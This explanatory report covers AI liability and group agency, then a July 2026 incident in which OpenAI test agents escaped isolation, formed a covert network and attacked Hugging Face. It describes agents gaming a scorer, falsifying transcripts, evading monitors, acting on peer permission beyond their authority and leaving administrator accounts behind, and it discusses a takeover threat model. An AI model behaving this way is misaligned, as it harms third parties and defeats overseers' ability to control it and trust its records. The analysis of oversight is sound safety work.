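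The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose agent had agreed to a bad contract. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove.

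Strict liability still requires proof of which product caused the harm. If agents from several companies worked together, even DeFA would identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases like those in Who&When. Its results could guide an investigation, but they would be poor grounds for ordering a company to pay. Legislators can reduce this problem by naming the responsible company in advance, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars.

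### When a group is itself an agent

The philosopher Christian List suggests that some groups can be responsible as groups. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even if it moves in patterns nobody planned.

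List sees companies as a model for closing responsibility gaps. Even when no employee, manager or director is individually liable for a harm, the company can be liable and pay compensation. Some countries also allow criminal cases against companies.

His conditions would exclude many groups of AI agents with emergent behaviour. The language models that converged on one letter in the naming game had no obvious shared goal, so they seem closer to the crowd. A team of agents with a common plan, a shared memory and control over its tools is closer to a company.

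A team that met the conditions would still not be a useful defendant. List himself asks how anyone could punish an AI system, since the usual sanction against a company is to take its assets. A team of agents may own nothing and may cease to exist when its task ends. A law could require it to hold money or insurance, but people would have to fund this, and owners might then use the team to limit their own liability. Until the law settles who funds such a team and who can shut it down, holding its owner liable seems safer.

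Some harm may not trace back to any one group either. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), by a co-author of the naming-game experiments, uses a distinction from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. An agent that makes a deal within its authority is an actor, and the deal binds the person it represents, who is the author. But when thousands of agents make deals, they can settle on prices and standard terms that no author approved.

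Baronchelli therefore asks whether people harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to put it right, whether or not that person caused the harm. For example, the company that runs a marketplace might be able to change its rules so that agents stop converging on a harmful term, even if nobody can establish which agent started it.

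## Agents that formed a network their operator did not know about: OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned the models and ran the test, so there was little doubt that it was accountable. But it did not realise that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

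The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI invited the three researchers, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), to study the agents' messages and transcripts. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

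In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

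The agents got past the restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Within hours they could produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. However, they had read a published description of the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

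### Who was in charge

One agent began to act as a coordinator, although nobody had appointed a leader. It joined about ten hours after the main message board started, and it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The older agent gave it a file of notes and unfinished projects. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

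Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were organising the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

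Delegation explains how an agent that sent a tenth of the assignments could influence so many others. Suppose a coordinator gives work to 10 agents, and each passes parts of it to 9 more. The coordinator has sent only 10 of the 100 assignments, but all 100 agents are working on its plan.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would help the group but would probably make the agents fail their own tasks. One recruiter argued to one agent that it had nothing to lose because it could no longer get a valid score.

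The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and only a shared file's "owner" was allowed to change it. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

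The rules often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally gave an order in another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, and they sent 429 signed messages. However, one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

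These rules could outweigh the agents' original instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. It treated the message as permission, although no agent had the authority to grant it.

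OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of cooperating probably came from training in which it rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. This is consistent with laboratory evidence that agents copy one another's cheating.

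### What OpenAI knew, and when

The table combines the dates in OpenAI's two accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet during training | One internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security alert led staff to the agents and their message board; the on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
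| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board; their leaders did not understand its significance |
| 8 July | Started new message boards, a day after testing resumed | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Unaware of the attack |
| 16 July | Still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
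| 17 July | Still active | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | Found evidence linking its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |
| 21 July | – | Publicly admitted its involvement |

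Hugging Face could not identify the attacker either. Its announcement, quoted in Scientific American, described "many thousands of individual actions" by an autonomous system and said the language model behind it was still unknown. The two companies made the connection when they compared evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced some of the same details during its investigation.

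OpenAI had signals of the problem before 8 July but failed to combine them. One team knew about the message board in May, and other staff found it again in June, but the leaders who handled the failure in July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

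OpenAI also had a better source of information in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. It already had programs that read this text and raised alarms. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

That claim is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. But the test used an incident that OpenAI had already studied, and the company used hindsight to improve its methods for finding such behaviour. It has not published the monitors' false alarm rate. An alarm would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

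### What the transcripts could show

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

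No person could have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and more than 160 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free usage from OpenAI. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

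GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them. A second reviewer based on the same model could have had the same blind spots. The quotations and message counts in their report are stronger evidence than its anecdotes, because the investigators could check a quotation against the transcript but often had to rely on the AI's summary of a long sequence of events.

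At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately altered. The true share is probably higher, because the investigators' automatic search missed some altered transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot. Larger ones might have been harder to detect, but Wijk and colleagues would then have expected to find some intermediate cases.

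OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, but OpenAI does not say whether they do. This gap is important for anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence. An investigator needs at least one record of an agent's actions that the agent cannot reach, such as a log of its network traffic kept by a separate computer.

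The agents' written reasoning revealed more than the record of their actions. At least a fifth of the agents openly discussed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and they seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Because these agents were mostly trying to fool a program, the same methods might reveal much less about agents that expected a person to read their reasoning.

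### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The agreement covered seven questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-ins, how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

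The end date excluded transcripts from 13 to 19 July, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems and, with it, more power to alter records. OpenAI copied the message board after that, on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they could not check without the transcripts from that week.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. The investigators partly conceded this, writing that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their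 conclusions.

The access was nevertheless unusually good. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in its data, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. The report also contains details that embarrass the company. The report's findings about how the agents worked together are therefore fairly trustworthy, but it provides almost no independent evidence about whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat.

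### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI blames cheating on tests combined with weak safeguards. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing their surroundings, and the test then gave persistent agents plenty of time on tasks they could not solve. The company called the incident a "warning shot", but in its technical report it also described the incident as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems during the test by a factor of more than 100.

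The link with unsolvable tasks supports this reading. The word "outlier" is harder to defend, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and OpenAI's own analysis showed that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, personally takes a more alarming view. She thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin with AI taking control of the company that built it. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden group of copies on an AI company's own computers within about six months. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. She also fears that this was the last clear warning, because later groups could hide their activity better.

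Her estimate of "half the distance" is a judgement, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. There is considerable evidence for the first steps. The agents worked on projects that outlasted individual members, made sacrifices for the group and tried to falsify records. The later steps require agents to deceive people over a long period, which these agents rarely tried to do, and in this incident they were trying to get a passing score on a test.

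Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, describes the events as coordination without a central mind. He compares the agents to an ant colony, which can solve problems that no single ant understands. The agents shared their discoveries through the board, so they did not need a commander with a complete picture of the operation. He warns that an auditor may not find the whole plan in any single transcript, and that accountability must not be lost because the activity is spread across models, tools and operators.

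After Baronchelli wrote, the investigators revealed how much work the coordinator had assigned. This complicates his account, because the group had leaders who influenced what hundreds of agents did. But the coordinator was not in charge of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that had started the board was the first to suggest looking for a way in, another agent found one, and others took over organising the attack. Leadership moved to whichever agents had made the latest advance, which fits Baronchelli's description better than a chain of command would.

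The difference matters to an operator who wants to stop such a group, because shutting down one agent might be enough if the group depends on a single leader. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. The cause is unknown, and so many ordinary agents also stopped that the effect of losing the coordinators cannot be separated out.

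Closing the communication channel did not work for long either. OpenAI erased the first message board, but agents created new ones within about a day after testing resumed. Failure attribution would also be of limited use, because several agents could have started the board and hundreds were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

### A second group, found by outsiders

On 4 September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a public website. The story drew on new research and two people familiar with the matter. The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, found that agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months.

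Nolan reported that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared advice on cheating on tests and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers inferred that the company's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

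OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. It regarded the case as similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

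Within days, researchers had linked the agents to at least 12 more websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. These agents had permission to use the web, so the researchers think they were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

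Better isolation would not have stopped these agents, because they did not need to escape from an isolated computer. Outsiders could find them because the agents left traces on public pages. The July message board was inside OpenAI's own network, so nobody outside the company could have found it that way.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

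### Faster halts and better monitors

OpenAI now requires programs to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or tests. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

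The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran commands there at 16:07. If the first step had triggered an alert, pausing the agents within 30 minutes, as the rule requires, would have prevented the second. The rule's burden depends on the number of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand during a test with 20,000 runs, staff would have to investigate 20 false alarms or stop harmless work. If that happened in every test, they might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

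In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In July, agents posted an average of about six messages or files in that time. A fast shutdown is useful once somebody has decided to act, but saving minutes on it would have changed very little in this case, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came more than eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

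Stopping the agents also does not remove what they have built. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model from the earlier ones found material those agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A complete halt therefore includes a search for accounts, programs and notes that a later group could use.

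OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case for the July test would have had to argue that the agents could reach neither the internet nor each other. In May, staff had seen evidence against both claims. A reviewer would have had to reject the argument if they knew about that evidence, but might well have accepted it if they knew only that OpenAI had tested its isolation. The new requirement will help only if warnings from one team reach the people who review another team's case.

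The same report shows that the first round of changes did not solve the problem. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

Monitoring written reasoning may become less effective. Nolan reported that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Some researchers therefore want to monitor a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. This activity takes the form of long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly, but newer tools translate some of it into ordinary text. Such a tool might reveal that an agent was trying to fool a scorer when it wrote that it was fixing a routine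 error.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, already runs monitors based on these tools. Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that translating internal activity into text is proving practical, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator can check an agent's account of its actions against a network log, but the translations are harder to check because there is no independent record of what the internal activity meant. A monitor that reads one agent at a time could also miss a plan spread across hundreds.
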